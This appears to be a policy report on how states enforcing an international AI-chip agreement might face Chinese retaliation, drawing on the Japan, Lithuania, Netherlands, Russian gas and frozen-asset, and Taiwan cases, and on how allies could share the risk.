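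Japan's dispute with China began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Such a threat is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. China demanded that she retract the statement, and she refused. In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone else who would use them to strengthen Japan's military.

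Japan had been through this before, during a diplomatic dispute with China in 2010. Its share of China's rare-earth exports fell from about half to 18% in October and 11% in November, according to the OECD. It rebounded in December, after the two governments resolved the dispute. China and Japan had nearly equal trading power at the time, by the measure used in *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026). By 2022, China was ahead of every economy in the study except the United States.

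The 2026 restrictions seem to have been narrow in practice. In Evenett's customs figures, China's magnet shipments to Japan in the six months to April 2026 were 50% above their earlier average. Buyers stocking up before the ban may explain some of the increase, and the total doesn't show whether defence companies got their magnets. But China would not have sold Japan that many magnets if it were cutting off Japanese industry.

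| | Lithuania | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 3 million people | About 18 million people | One of the five largest economies |
| What China used | Its own market, and access to it for firms using Lithuanian parts | Chips that pass through factories in China | Goods with military uses |
| Speed of the main measure | About two weeks after the office opened | Days | About two months |
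| Outcome | Held firm for four years, then sought a new name for the office | Suspended its order in under two months | Refused to retract; magnet imports rose |

The kind of dependence matters more than size, since Lithuania held out far longer than the larger Netherlands. Lithuania lost customers and could look for others, while European carmakers lost a part they needed to finish a car, and qualifying a new supplier takes months. Japan's size probably helped, because it buys a great deal from China, and it had also cut its need for rare earths after 2010. With only three cases, though, other explanations are easy to find. For example, the Dutch could suspend an order without much embarrassment once supplies resumed, whereas Takaichi would have had to take back a statement about national survival.

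### If the small state finds the broken seals

If a small state's inspectors found tampering, it would most likely be in a data centre on the state's own territory, perhaps one that rents computing power to a Chinese company. The government would then have to decide whether to publish the finding, knowing that it might face retaliation alone while every member of the agreement benefited.

In the earlier example, punishing was worth 20 and directly cost 5. If ten members share the net gain of 15 equally, each gets 1.5. If the state that made the finding expects a 50% chance of retaliation, with a loss of 6, its expected loss is 3, so it does better to keep quiet. Yet the ten members together would be 12 better off if it spoke, even after counting that expected loss. Fear of retaliation would then keep the violation from becoming known at all, whereas in the earlier model it mainly lowered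 the chance of punishment after detection.

Small states that act first have reason to expect trouble. *Economic Power in International Trade* classifies 45 decisions to use trade coercion by which side the trading relationship favoured. The stronger side made 32 of the 36 decisions that opened a dispute, but only three of the nine decisions to retaliate. Weaker states have usually been the ones retaliating against stronger ones. If a small country penalised China, any retaliation would come from the stronger state, and the record has few examples of that.

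Ruginienė's criticism suggests lining up allies before announcing anything. One former senior official told Asia Society that Lithuania could have given other EU governments better notice, and the announcement took Lithuanian companies by surprise. A government holding a doctored chip could show it privately to the other members and let the whole group announce the finding. It would also do well to warn companies that buy parts from China, as well as foreign companies that buy from its exporters. But each government that sees the evidence early could ask for a delay, and the weeks of consultation give the violator time to replace the chip.

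Hosting the inspectorate carries a different risk. China's quarrel with Lithuania was about an office in Lithuania, and Beijing could see hosting an inspectorate it had not agreed to as a similar offence. The host would be much safer if China had signed the agreement. Austria, for example, hosts the IAEA, and few people treat the agency's findings as Austrian policy.

Inspectors travelling to China would still need protection. In late 2021 China told Lithuanian embassy staff in Beijing that it would invalidate their diplomatic identity cards, which put their immunity in doubt, and Lithuania evacuated the embassy. An inspectorate could make its inspectors less vulnerable by issuing their papers itself, through an international body that China belonged to, and by recruiting them from many countries. China would then have no obvious reason to turn them away over a dispute with the country hosting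 the inspectorate.

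## How did Russia retaliate against sanctions after 2022?

Several governments suspended or dropped penalties when China retaliated or seemed likely to, but Russia had less success. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies imposed sanctions, including a freeze on about €300 billion of Russian state assets. Russia responded by cutting off most of Europe's pipeline gas, but the EU kept adding sanctions. Fear of Russian retaliation had more effect later, when the EU considered lending the frozen money to Ukraine.

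### Gas for roubles

DW's *Putin* (2022) reports that on 23 March 2022 President Vladimir Putin announced that "unfriendly" countries would have to pay for Russian gas in roubles, because the asset freeze had destroyed Moscow's trust. Most buyers had been paying in euros or dollars. The rule applied from 1 April to pipeline gas but apparently not to liquefied natural gas, which travels by ship, according to Morgan Lewis' *Europe to Pay for Russian Gas in Rubles* (2022).

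Russia demanded that European gas buyers pay foreign currency into an account at Gazprombank, a subsidiary of the state gas company Gazprom. The bank would convert the money into roubles and move it to a second account in the buyer's name, according to The New Arab's *Putin warns 'unfriendly EU countries' they must open ruble accounts*. The price stayed the same. European companies risked breaking EU sanctions if they agreed and losing their gas if they refused. Between 27 April and 1 June Russia cut off six buyers that refused, according to Natural Gas World, which described the demand as a test of the EU's unity. Large German and Italian importers opened the accounts and kept their supply for the time being.

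### Closing Nord Stream in steps

Russia then reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, its largest pipeline to Europe, which ran under the Baltic Sea to Germany. The table combines figures from Enerdata's *Russia's Gazprom slashes gas supply to Europe via Nord Stream 1*, Deb (2022) and Natural Gas World's *Russian gas supply decline continues through October*. The volumes for 16 June and 27 July are calculated from Deb's percentages.

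| Date in 2022 | Flow, million cubic metres a day | Russia's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 167 | |
| Mid-June | 100 | Late return of equipment from repair, faulty motors |
| 16 June | About 67 | A Siemens turbine stuck in Canada |
| 27 July | About 33 | A safety regulator's order to stop another turbine |
| 31 August | 0 | Equipment failure |

The explanations for the cuts were weak. Canada's sanctions held up the turbine at first, but Gazprom still wouldn't take it back after Canada issued a special permit for its return. Berlin saw no technical reason for the cuts, and Kremlin insiders said privately that they were meant to pressure the EU over sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *European Gas Set for Another Weekly Gain on Tight Russian Supply*. Like China's slow export licences, the turbine excuse let Russia do harm without admitting it. Cutting in steps also let Gazprom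 keep selling some gas while it threatened to stop the rest.

Russia had already stopped sending gas through Nord Stream when explosions wrecked most of the system in late September 2022. German prosecutors suspect a group of Ukrainians, so the explosions shouldn't be counted as Russian retaliation.

Some of the gas shortage came before the sanctions. The IEA's *Gas Market Lessons from the 2022-2023 Energy Crisis* (2025) reports that Russian pipeline deliveries to Europe in the last quarter of 2021 were about 25% lower than a year earlier. Gazprom had stopped short-notice sales of extra gas and had not refilled the European storage sites it controlled. Europe therefore had unusually little gas in storage when the war began.

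### What did the cuts cost Europe?

Russian pipeline deliveries to the EU were on course to total about 60 billion cubic metres in 2022, down from 140 billion in 2021, according to the IEA's *How to Avoid Gas Shortages in the European Union in 2023* (2022). S&P Global (2022) reported that the benchmark European gas price reached a record €319.98 per megawatt-hour on 26 August. Prices that summer averaged four times their summer 2021 level.

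Europe replaced much of the Russian gas it lost with LNG, importing 64 billion cubic metres more than in 2021. World LNG supply grew by only 25 billion, so most of the extra cargoes came from buyers that Europe outbid. Asian imports fell by nearly 30 billion cubic metres and Latin American imports by 9 billion. The outbid buyers included poorer Asian countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan, which had little to do with the sanctions. Europe's gas demand also fell by 14%.

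European governments spent more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 to shield households and companies from high energy prices, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025). In the typical member state, economic growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points a year lower than the European Commission had forecast before the war. Both figures reflect the war itself as well as the retaliation, because the war frightened investors and disrupted trade in food and oil. The Council also had a legal reason to stress the damage, since it could adopt the regulation only in response to economic difficulties. Still, the gas cuts were very expensive and probably cost far more than any retaliation China has yet carried out.

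Europe now depends much less on Russian gas, which met about 40% of EU demand in 2021. It made up 20% of EU gas imports in the third quarter of 2024, according to the *New Quarterly Report on the European Gas markets Q3 2024* (2024). That share was five points higher than a year earlier, but the volume was 64% below its 2021 level. In the third quarter of 2025, Russia supplied 12% of the EU's pipeline imports, or 5 billion cubic metres, according to the European Commission. This is about a seventh of the 2021 rate, though it excludes Russian LNG. Part of the latest fall occurred because Ukraine ended the transit of Russian gas across its territory in January 2025. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to phase out the remaining imports by late 2027.

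### What did Russia lose?

Russia may have lost no revenue at first by withholding gas from Europe, since an exporter that sells half as much gas at four times the price takes in twice as much money. But prices fell, and by the summer of 2025 gas cost about €33 per megawatt-hour, roughly a tenth of the record. The IEA notes that Russia couldn't send the withheld gas to other buyers, because the pipelines from those fields ran to Europe. Gazprom reported a net loss for 2023, its first in more than two decades.

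Russia's other measures did less damage. From the end of May 2022 until the end of the year, it required government permission to export neon and other noble gases. Chip makers use neon in the lasers that print circuits onto many chips, and the invasion had already halted production at Ukraine's two main suppliers. Neon prices jumped, but chip makers had stocks, learned to recycle more of the gas and bought more from China. No major chip factory seems to have closed for lack of it.

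Russia also took over foreign companies. In July 2023 Putin put the Russian businesses of Danone, a French food company, and Carlsberg, a Danish brewer, under temporary state management. Both companies sold those businesses to Russian buyers in 2024. Other companies that wanted to leave Russia had to pay special taxes and often couldn't take their money out. In September 2025 Putin signed a decree to speed up the sale of seized assets. These seizures hurt the owners badly but gave their governments little reason to lift sanctions, since doing so wouldn't necessarily get the businesses back. Russia has more leverage from the businesses it hasn't seized.

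### Why did the sanctions continue?

The main reason is probably that Russia was trying to conquer a neighbouring country. European governments thought they might be next, so they put a very high value on punishing Russia. In the earlier model, $B$ was large enough to outweigh even a large $R$.

By cutting gas supplies to the EU, Russia also used up its best means of deterring further sanctions. In the example with invented numbers, the enforcing state held back from a penalty worth 20 because it would directly lose 5 and face a 50% chance of losing another 40. If the violator has already inflicted 30 of that 40 and can't do so again, the expected loss from the next penalty falls from 25 to $5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10$, so the enforcing state goes ahead. By the winter of 2022 the EU had lost most of its Russian pipeline gas and had little more to lose by adding sanctions. A government that wants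 to deter further penalties would do better to cut supplies only partway, as China did with rare earths.

Dependence on Russian gas affected which sanctions the EU chose. In 2022, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not pipeline gas, since a gas ban would have hurt its own members most. Looking only at the sanctions it imposed therefore understates how much Russia's leverage mattered.

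### The frozen money in Brussels

Most of the Russian central bank's frozen reserves in the EU are at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. Belgium puts the sum at about €185 billion, while *The Ukraine Reparations Loan* (Tordoir and Paduano, 2025) puts it at €193 billion. As the bonds matured, they turned into cash that Euroclear couldn't pay out. The EU took most of the interest on this cash for Ukraine but did not take the cash itself.

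In 2025 the European Commission proposed a "reparations loan". Euroclear and other institutions would lend up to €210 billion of the Russian central bank's frozen cash to the Commission, which would lend it to Ukraine without interest. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations, and Russia's central bank could then recover its money. The Commission didn't regard this as confiscation because Russia would formally keep its claim. Putin called using the funds "theft" and promised countermeasures.

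Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, opposed the plan in a letter to the Commission, which Liboreiro (2025) describes in *'Fundamentally wrong': Belgian prime minister doubles down on opposition to reparations loan*. He worried that if a court or a peace deal gave Russia its reserves back, Euroclear would owe money that Ukraine had already spent. He also worried that Russia might retaliate by getting friendly countries to seize assets that Euroclear holds there, and that other countries might move their reserves out of Europe. He demanded unconditional guarantees from the other member states, and compared the risk to a plane crash, which is unlikely but disastrous.

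That comparison makes sense for a country of Belgium's size. A 2% chance of owing €185 billion is an expected loss of only €3.7 billion, but the full sum is about 30% of Belgium's annual output. De Wever also said Moscow had made clear that "Belgium and I personally will feel the consequences for eternity", as quoted in ECFR's *Seven things to know about the EU’s €90bn loan to Ukraine*.

Tordoir and Paduano think Belgium exaggerated the danger. They argue convincingly that Euroclear could find the cash if it suddenly had to repay Russia. EU banking rules would give it 90 days before a missed payment counted as a default, and it could borrow from a central bank while the other states raised the money they had guaranteed. But the 90 days wouldn't help if a court in a third country seized Euroclear's property. They also argue that Russia has no good court to sue in, because it rejects the tribunals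 named in its investment treaty with Belgium. This is less convincing, since Russia rejected such tribunals in cases brought against it and might accept one for a case of its own.

The guarantees were also incomplete. The Commission wanted to divide them according to the size of each country's economy, with Germany covering €51.3 billion. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria and Malta were reluctant or opposed, which left a possible gap of €9.2 billion. Italy, due to cover €25.1 billion, also had doubts. Italy holds very little of the Russian central bank's money, but the Italian bank UniCredit had more than $10 billion in Russia. ECFR suggests that threats to seize the assets of companies like UniCredit may explain Italy's position. If so, Putin gained more influence over the EU from the companies still in Russia than from those he had already seized.

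### Borrowing instead

The EU made two opposing decisions that December. On 12 December it made the freeze on Russia's money harder to lift. Renewing the old sanctions required a unanimous vote every six months, which gave Hungary a regular chance to demand concessions. The new regulation used an emergency article of the EU treaties that requires only a qualified majority. It forbids returning the money until Russia ends the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. It also stops Russia from enforcing related court judgments inside the EU.

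A week later, EU leaders decided against using the Russian assets for now. Instead, they agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets, secured by the EU budget, and exempted the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia from contributing. The European Council (2025) asked officials to keep working on the reparations loan and reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay the new debt. According to IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025), the asset plan had proved unworkable "above all due to resistance from Belgium". Reuters' *Ukraine welcomes EUR90bn EU loan despite lack of deal on Russian assets* (2025) reported Putin as saying that the EU backed away because it would have faced serious repercussions.

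Putin was probably partly right. But having to return money after losing in court isn't retaliation in the usual sense, and Belgium might have objected to that risk even without Russian threats. De Wever also argued that using the assets could get in the way of a peace deal, and that joint borrowing would be cheaper once governments counted all the risks. Fear of reprisals was one of several reasons, and it's hard to tell how much it mattered.

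### Russia sued anyway

Leaving the frozen money alone didn't protect Euroclear, which Russia's central bank had already sued in Moscow in December 2025. In May 2026 the court awarded the bank 18.2 trillion roubles, more than $230 billion, and later allowed immediate enforcement. This raised concerns that Russia would go after Euroclear's assets outside Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Euroclear sued the central bank in Brussels in June. The central bank is also challenging the December regulation at the EU's General Court, arguing that the freeze required a unanimous vote, as O'Kane (2026) explains in *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*.

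In August 2026 Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Spain asked the Commission to look for new ways to use the Russian assets. Belgium's defence minister replied that the matter was closed, according to Euractiv's *Belgien lehnt den Einsatz russischer Vermögenswerte für die Ukraine entschieden ab*. In October Belgian Prime Minister De Wever criticised his Dutch counterpart for saying he wanted to "take that money", and warned other leaders that even saying such things could have legal consequences (The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026)). Euroclear's chief executive said in November that the company could not survive a unilateral confiscation, however much capital it had, and that investors already doubted the rule of law in the EU, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы*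 (2026).

The EU needs more money for Ukraine. In November the Commission proposed lending another €45 billion, again through joint debt, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen proposes €45bn loan to Ukraine backed by joint debt* (2026). A summit on 27 November ended without agreement. Twenty-four of the 27 members supported the loan, but its guarantee needed all of them, and Germany insisted that everyone share the cost, as Eyal (2026) reports in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*. Leaders will try again in mid-December. Because the EU avoided the risk of using Russia's money, the cost has fallen to European taxpayers, and their governments can't agree how to divide it.

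### How far is Russia a model for China?

Russia's main chokepoint was gas, and it lasted only until Europe could find other supplies. China has several, including magnets, gallium and the packaging of simple chips, so it could use one and still threaten to use the others. These are also harder to replace than gas. In 2022 tankers were already carrying gas around the world, and Europe could outbid other buyers for it, but there is no comparable supply of magnets made outside China to buy.

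Retaliation also costs China less than it cost Russia. Gas exports to Europe were among Russia's most valuable businesses, whereas China earns only a few billion dollars a year from rare earths and could restrict them for much longer. China's economy is roughly nine times the size of Russia's, and foreign companies have far more invested there. Penalties on China would therefore cost the countries imposing them more, even if China did not retaliate.

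The cause of the penalties matters at least as much. European voters put up with very high gas bills because of a war on their own continent, and would probably accept much less hardship over chip tampering. For all these reasons, the fact that Europe kept its sanctions after 2022 is weak evidence that governments would stand up to China over tampered chips.

The dispute over the frozen reserves is probably a better guide. The EU did not have to use the money, it had months to think about what might go wrong, and one small member would have carried most of the risk. A decision to punish tampering could be similar. If the penalty depended on ASML's machines, for example, the Dutch government would have good reason to ask for the guarantees that Belgium wanted.

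## Could pressure on Taiwan be used to block chip penalties?

A ban on selling AI chips would depend on Taiwan even more than on the Netherlands, because Taiwan makes most of the chips. Beijing, which claims the island, could threaten it to deter Washington from imposing a penalty, or could demand concessions on Taiwan in return for tolerating one. A threat to blockade the island over a chip penalty would be hard to believe. Bargaining over Taiwan is more plausible and already happening, though apparently not yet over chips.

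### Supplier and hostage

Taiwanese companies make more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association gave a similar figure for 2019, when they put Taiwan's share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips at 92%. TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, where it has promised to invest $165 billion, so Taiwan's share may have fallen slightly. But TSMC also does much of the packaging that joins an AI chip to its memory, and most of that work is still in Taiwan.

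Taiwan has its own export controls. A Taiwanese company needs a permit to sell strategic technology to anyone on a government list, and in June 2025 Taiwan added 601 foreign entities to the list, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. American rules had already stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so the listing probably mattered more to the Taiwanese firms that supply materials and equipment to Chinese chip plants, or help build them.

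If China signed an international chip agreement, it would probably insist on excluding Taiwan, as it does with most international bodies. Taiwan's willingness to act under its own law could then be important, because it could still apply the penalties through its own list. The United States could also require TSMC to comply with them directly, because American export controls cover many foreign chips made with American tools.

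Taiwan has also tried using chips to retaliate. In September 2025 it announced that it would require permits for chip sales to South Africa, which had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital. It suspended the plan two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa is a small customer, so the threat put little of Taiwan's trade at risk. China and Hong Kong bought nearly a third of Taiwan's exports in 2024, so Taiwan would risk far more by threatening them.

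### What Beijing has already done

China has put pressure on Taiwan in many ways short of war. The table runs roughly from the mildest step to the most severe.

| Step | Instance | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ban | March 2021: China stopped buying Taiwanese pineapples | China said it had found pests |
| Loss of tariff preferences | June 2024: China ended lower tariffs on 134 products | President Lai Ching-te had taken office the month before |
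| Export ban on named organisations | July 2025: eight Taiwanese organisations, mostly in aerospace and defence, lost access to Chinese goods with military uses | A month after Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC |
| Diplomatic isolation | April 2026: three African states withdrew permission for Lai's aircraft to cross their airspace | China had allegedly threatened them |
| Cyberattacks | 2025: an average of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day on critical infrastructure | Count by Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which blames China |
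| Cable cutting | February 2025: a freighter with a Chinese crew cut a cable to the Penghu islands | A Taiwanese court jailed the captain for three years |
| Military exercises | December 2025: live-fire drills around the island | Washington had just approved an $11 billion arms package |
| Quarantine | February 2024: Chinese coast guards boarded a Taiwanese tourist boat near Kinmen | A single boarding, far short of a full quarantine |
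| Blockade | Never, but an October 2024 exercise rehearsed closing ports | Days after a speech by Lai on Taiwan's status |

No entry is clearly a response to chip controls. The export ban of July 2025 comes closest in time, but China accused its targets of supporting Taiwanese independence, did not target TSMC, and acted on the day Taiwan's annual military exercises began. The cable case is also uncertain, since nobody has proved that Beijing ordered the captain to cut the cable.

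The flight case resembles Lithuania's because China seems to have worked through third countries. President Lai was due to visit Eswatini, Taiwan's last diplomatic partner in Africa, when the Seychelles, Mauritius and Madagascar withdrew his flight clearances. Taipei Times' *Legislature condemns China’s obstruction* (2026) quotes an unnamed Taiwanese security official saying China had threatened to revoke the three countries' debt relief, halt financing and impose sanctions. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, called this a new tactic. *賴清德專機遭撤飛航許可 美國動起來促ICAO要求非洲兩小國解釋* (顏, 2026) reports that in November the United States urged the UN's civil aviation organisation to seek an explanation from two of the three countries. If China can get three governments to close their airspace to Lai, it could probably get some to ignore banned chips passing through their ports.

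In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan and describe this as customs enforcement. A blockade would use the navy to close Taiwan's ports, which most governments would treat as an act of war. Even a quarantine could be dangerous, because Taiwan generates over 40% of its electricity from imported gas and its legal minimum gas reserve covers only about 11 days. Without firing a shot, China could threaten the power supply of every chip factory on the island by turning back a few gas tankers.

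### What would a blockade cost?

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics published estimates of how much a year-long blockade or a war would reduce economic output in the first year.

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 5% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| War that draws in the United States | About 10% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 40% |

In the blockade scenario, Taiwan can't trade with the rest of the world. The estimates combine the loss of Taiwanese chips with disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and a shock to financial markets. Much of China's loss therefore depends on how other countries respond, and it would be smaller if they imposed no sanctions and investors stayed calm.

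In a narrower analysis in 2022, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue for companies that need Taiwanese chips. The estimate may be too low because it leaves out sanctions and any military response. But it also includes some disrupted activity that companies would manage to save.

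Both estimates predate much of the boom in AI data centres, so losing Taiwan's chips would probably hurt more now. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics warned that a conflict could severely limit supplies for cars, planes, smartphones and AI data centres, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026).

### Would anyone believe the threat?

A loss of 8.9% would cost China about $1.7 trillion in a year, about a hundred times what Nvidia earned there in its best recent year. The chips are worth more to China than it pays for them, but even if they were worth ten times as much as it pays, a blockade would cost about ten times their value. It also might not get the chips back, since it would stop the factories that make them.

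Beijing could make smaller threats more credibly, but they might not be enough. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the enforcing state gained 15 from punishing, before counting retaliation. Suppose it would lose 5 from a week of military exercises around Taiwan. It would still punish, even if it knew the exercises were coming. But if it would lose 3,000 from a blockade, it would hold back if it put the chance of one above 0.5%. No intelligence service can tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.8% one, so a nervous cabinet might give in to a threat it was almost sure was a bluff.

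Exercises can also raise the risk of a larger conflict, even if China hasn't decided on a blockade. If it sends enough ships and aircraft close to Taiwan, a collision could start a fight neither side had planned. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". China has an advantage in exercises because it can hold them near Taiwan every week at little cost. It doesn't have escalation dominance, meaning an advantage at every level of conflict, since American forces might intervene against a blockade.

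Beijing would be much more likely to consider a blockade if it already wanted one for other reasons. A chip penalty might then serve as a pretext, or be one of several grievances during a crisis over Taiwan's status. An enforcing state should therefore worry more about punishing China during such a crisis than when tensions are low.

### The arms package

Taiwan has spent much of 2026 waiting for President Trump to approve a $14 billion package of American weapons. The package includes Patriot missiles, a command system and an air defence radar, and Taiwan expects to pay for it from a $25 billion defence bill that its parliament passed in May, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026).

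The best evidence that the arms sale depends on China comes from Trump. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, he told Fox News, "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China," and called the package "a very good negotiating chip". Fortune notes that he didn't say what he wanted in return, though he had been asking China to buy more American goods and help pressure Iran. A week later, Taiwan said Washington hadn't told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*).

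Other evidence comes from anonymous sources. On 12 September, The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026) reported that China had told Washington it would call off Xi's visit later that month if Trump approved any new sales first. Ten days later, three sources told Reuters that China also wanted the United States to stop delivering weapons Taiwan had already ordered, and was offering to help pressure Iran in return. AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026) carries that report and quotes a White House official as saying Trump would decide on the arms package fairly soon. The visit went ahead, and the package stayed on hold.

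Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) reports analysts' view that Washington could delay the sale because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year. This is a reasonable inference, but there are other explanations. Officials said in May that they were checking whether the United States had enough weapons for its operations against Iran. The delay also seems to have begun before the May summit. ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reports that Washington paused the sale after that meeting, but Congress had approved the package in January, and in May Fortune was already reporting that it had been held up for months.

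Washington also approved the $11 billion arms package for Taiwan in December 2025, less than two months after the Busan truce. China sanctioned American arms makers and held live-fire drills, but it kept the truce. This suggests Trump could have approved the second package without losing rare earth supplies, though Xi might have cancelled a visit that Trump badly wanted before the midterm elections.

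### Transits and an aid package

In July 2025 the Trump administration refused to let Taiwan's President Lai stop in New York on the way to Latin America after China objected, according to The Irish Times' *Trump blocks Taiwan’s president from New York stopover* (2025). Bloomberg's *Taiwan President’s Bad Week Hangs on US Trade Deal Outcome* (2025) attributes the refusal to fears for trade talks with China. But Taiwan's government said Lai had no travel plans because of natural disasters at home and tariff negotiations with the United States, according to an AP story carried by Newsday.

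The press accounts are probably closer to the truth, because Taiwan had an obvious reason not to embarrass Washington. China has objected to such stops before, but American governments have usually allowed them in some form. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP reminded Secretary of State Marco Rubio of this long precedent.

That September, the Washington Post reported that Trump had declined to approve $400 million in military aid to Taiwan while he was negotiating on trade and a possible summit. A White House official said the decision wasn't final, according to CTV News. The timing fits the idea that Taiwan was part of the bargaining, but the report doesn't show that China asked for the aid to stop.

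### Xi's demand in November

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he raised Taiwan again and said the United States "must keep doing the right thing" to avoid "great turbulence" in relations, according to the translation in ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The official English version, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), leaves out "keep". The word may matter because it implies that Beijing was fairly satisfied with what Washington was doing, which then included holding up the arms package.

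Xinhua also reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, which is long-standing American wording. In September Xi had pressed him to go further and "oppose" independence, according to *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (The New Indian Express, 2026). By November, China had obtained a long delay to one arms sale but no public change in American policy. At the September meeting, Trump had defended the sales to Xi as routine and asked whether China would like to buy American weapons too, according to the American ambassador, quoted in *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (Finley, 2026).

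No public evidence shows that China has offered to accept chip controls in return for concessions on Taiwan, or has threatened Taiwan because of those controls. The reported bargaining concerned Iran, trade and the summits themselves, and China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls. Ng reports that the two sides had still not settled their disputes over AI chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

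### If Taiwan paid for the penalty

The arms package still suggests how a chip penalty could become linked to Taiwan. If China was willing to cancel a summit over missiles, it could threaten to cancel one over a blacklisting. Beijing would lose very little by carrying out the threat, so Washington would have good reason to believe it. A president who wanted the meeting might delay the penalty until afterwards, then delay it again for the next summit.

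Washington might also impose the penalty and then try to calm Beijing by cancelling an arms sale. This could leave the violator with little reason to regret tampering, even though enforcement would appear to have succeeded. In the earlier example, the violator lost 100 from the penalty. If it valued a concession on Taiwan at 60, its net loss would be only 40. With an 80% chance of detection and a gain of 30 from tampering, the chance of punishment after detection would have to be above about 94% to deter it, compared with 37.5% before. Xi has called Taiwan the most important issue in relations with the United States, so he might well value such a concession more than the chips.

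Taiwan would have no say in this bargain. In 1982 the United States assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing before selling arms, but Trump has openly made a sale depend on China. If a Taiwanese government expected American penalties to hurt Taiwan, it might be slower to investigate its own exporters or add Chinese companies to its list. There is little sign of this so far. Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC even after years of Chinese pressure, and it needs American goodwill too much to risk being unreliable on chips.

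### Does dependence on Taiwanese chips hold Beijing back?

In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". The argument is that China needs Taiwanese chips for its own factories, and that other countries need them so badly that they would resist any attempt to cut off the supply. The blockade estimates partly support this, since they show China losing a larger share of its output than the United States. China's behaviour also fits the argument, since it has banned Taiwanese fruit and fish and withdrawn tariff preferences on petrochemicals and machinery, but has mostly kept buying Taiwan's chips.

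Critics reply that Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons and might accept huge economic losses to get it, as Russia did in Ukraine. The absence of a blockade doesn't prove that the shield works, because China may have held back out of fear of the American navy or doubts about its own. Even if the shield works, it probably deters only the most extreme steps. China can keep using military exercises, cyberattacks and diplomatic pressure, because they don't interrupt chip exports.

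Chip penalties may make China less reluctant to blockade Taiwan. If China already can't buy Taiwan's best chips, it loses less when the factories stop, while its American rivals lose the chips they rely on most. The effect is probably modest, because China would still need Taiwan's ordinary chips, and disrupted shipping, sanctions and frightened investors would still make a blockade very expensive. But a total ban would remove more of China's stake in those factories than a limited one, which is an argument for leaving a punished state some access to chips.

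Trump has said he would like every chip maker in Taiwan to move to the United States, and Taiwan has promised $250 billion of investment in American chipmaking, including TSMC's Arizona plants. If those plants eventually made most of Nvidia's chips, a threat to Taiwan would put less pressure on the United States, which could also enforce a chip ban without much help from Taipei, but it would have one less reason to defend the island.

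## Can allies protect a state that enforces?

Taiwan could suffer from a chip penalty that Washington chose, and Lithuania suffered for a decision it made before its allies were ready. Both would face less risk if other states shared it. Allies can absorb some of the harm, for example by buying goods that China has blocked or by sharing stocks of minerals. In the earlier model, this lowers $R$, the damage from retaliation. Allies can also threaten to hit back together, which lowers $r$, the chance of retaliation. So far, they have done more to absorb harm than to threaten a joint response.

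### Loans, purchases and stockpiles

Loans are the easiest help for allies to offer, but Lithuania's exporters left most of their emergency loans unused because they needed customers. Purchases help more when China blocks a country's exports, as long as its allies want the goods, but neither loans nor purchases help a carmaker that can't get magnets.

Allies would need shared stockpiles for that, and oil provides a precedent. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Members that are net importers must hold at least 90 days' worth of imports, and members can release stocks together in an emergency. A rare-earth reserve would be far cheaper, going by the IEA's estimate, but harder to use. Many refineries can process the same crude oil, whereas a motor needs a magnet of a particular grade and shape. A reserve of metals would therefore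 help only if factories outside China could turn them into the right magnets.

The EU has started to prepare. In July 2026 its executive, the European Commission, was setting up an emergency task force to find other sources of rare earths, possibly with EU money, according to *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety* (Ma, 2026). It has also backed 46 mineral projects worth €21 billion, which should increase European supplies by 2030, according to *EU prepares for possible China trade war with €21bn minerals push* (The News International, 2026), but that is too late for a dispute in 2027.

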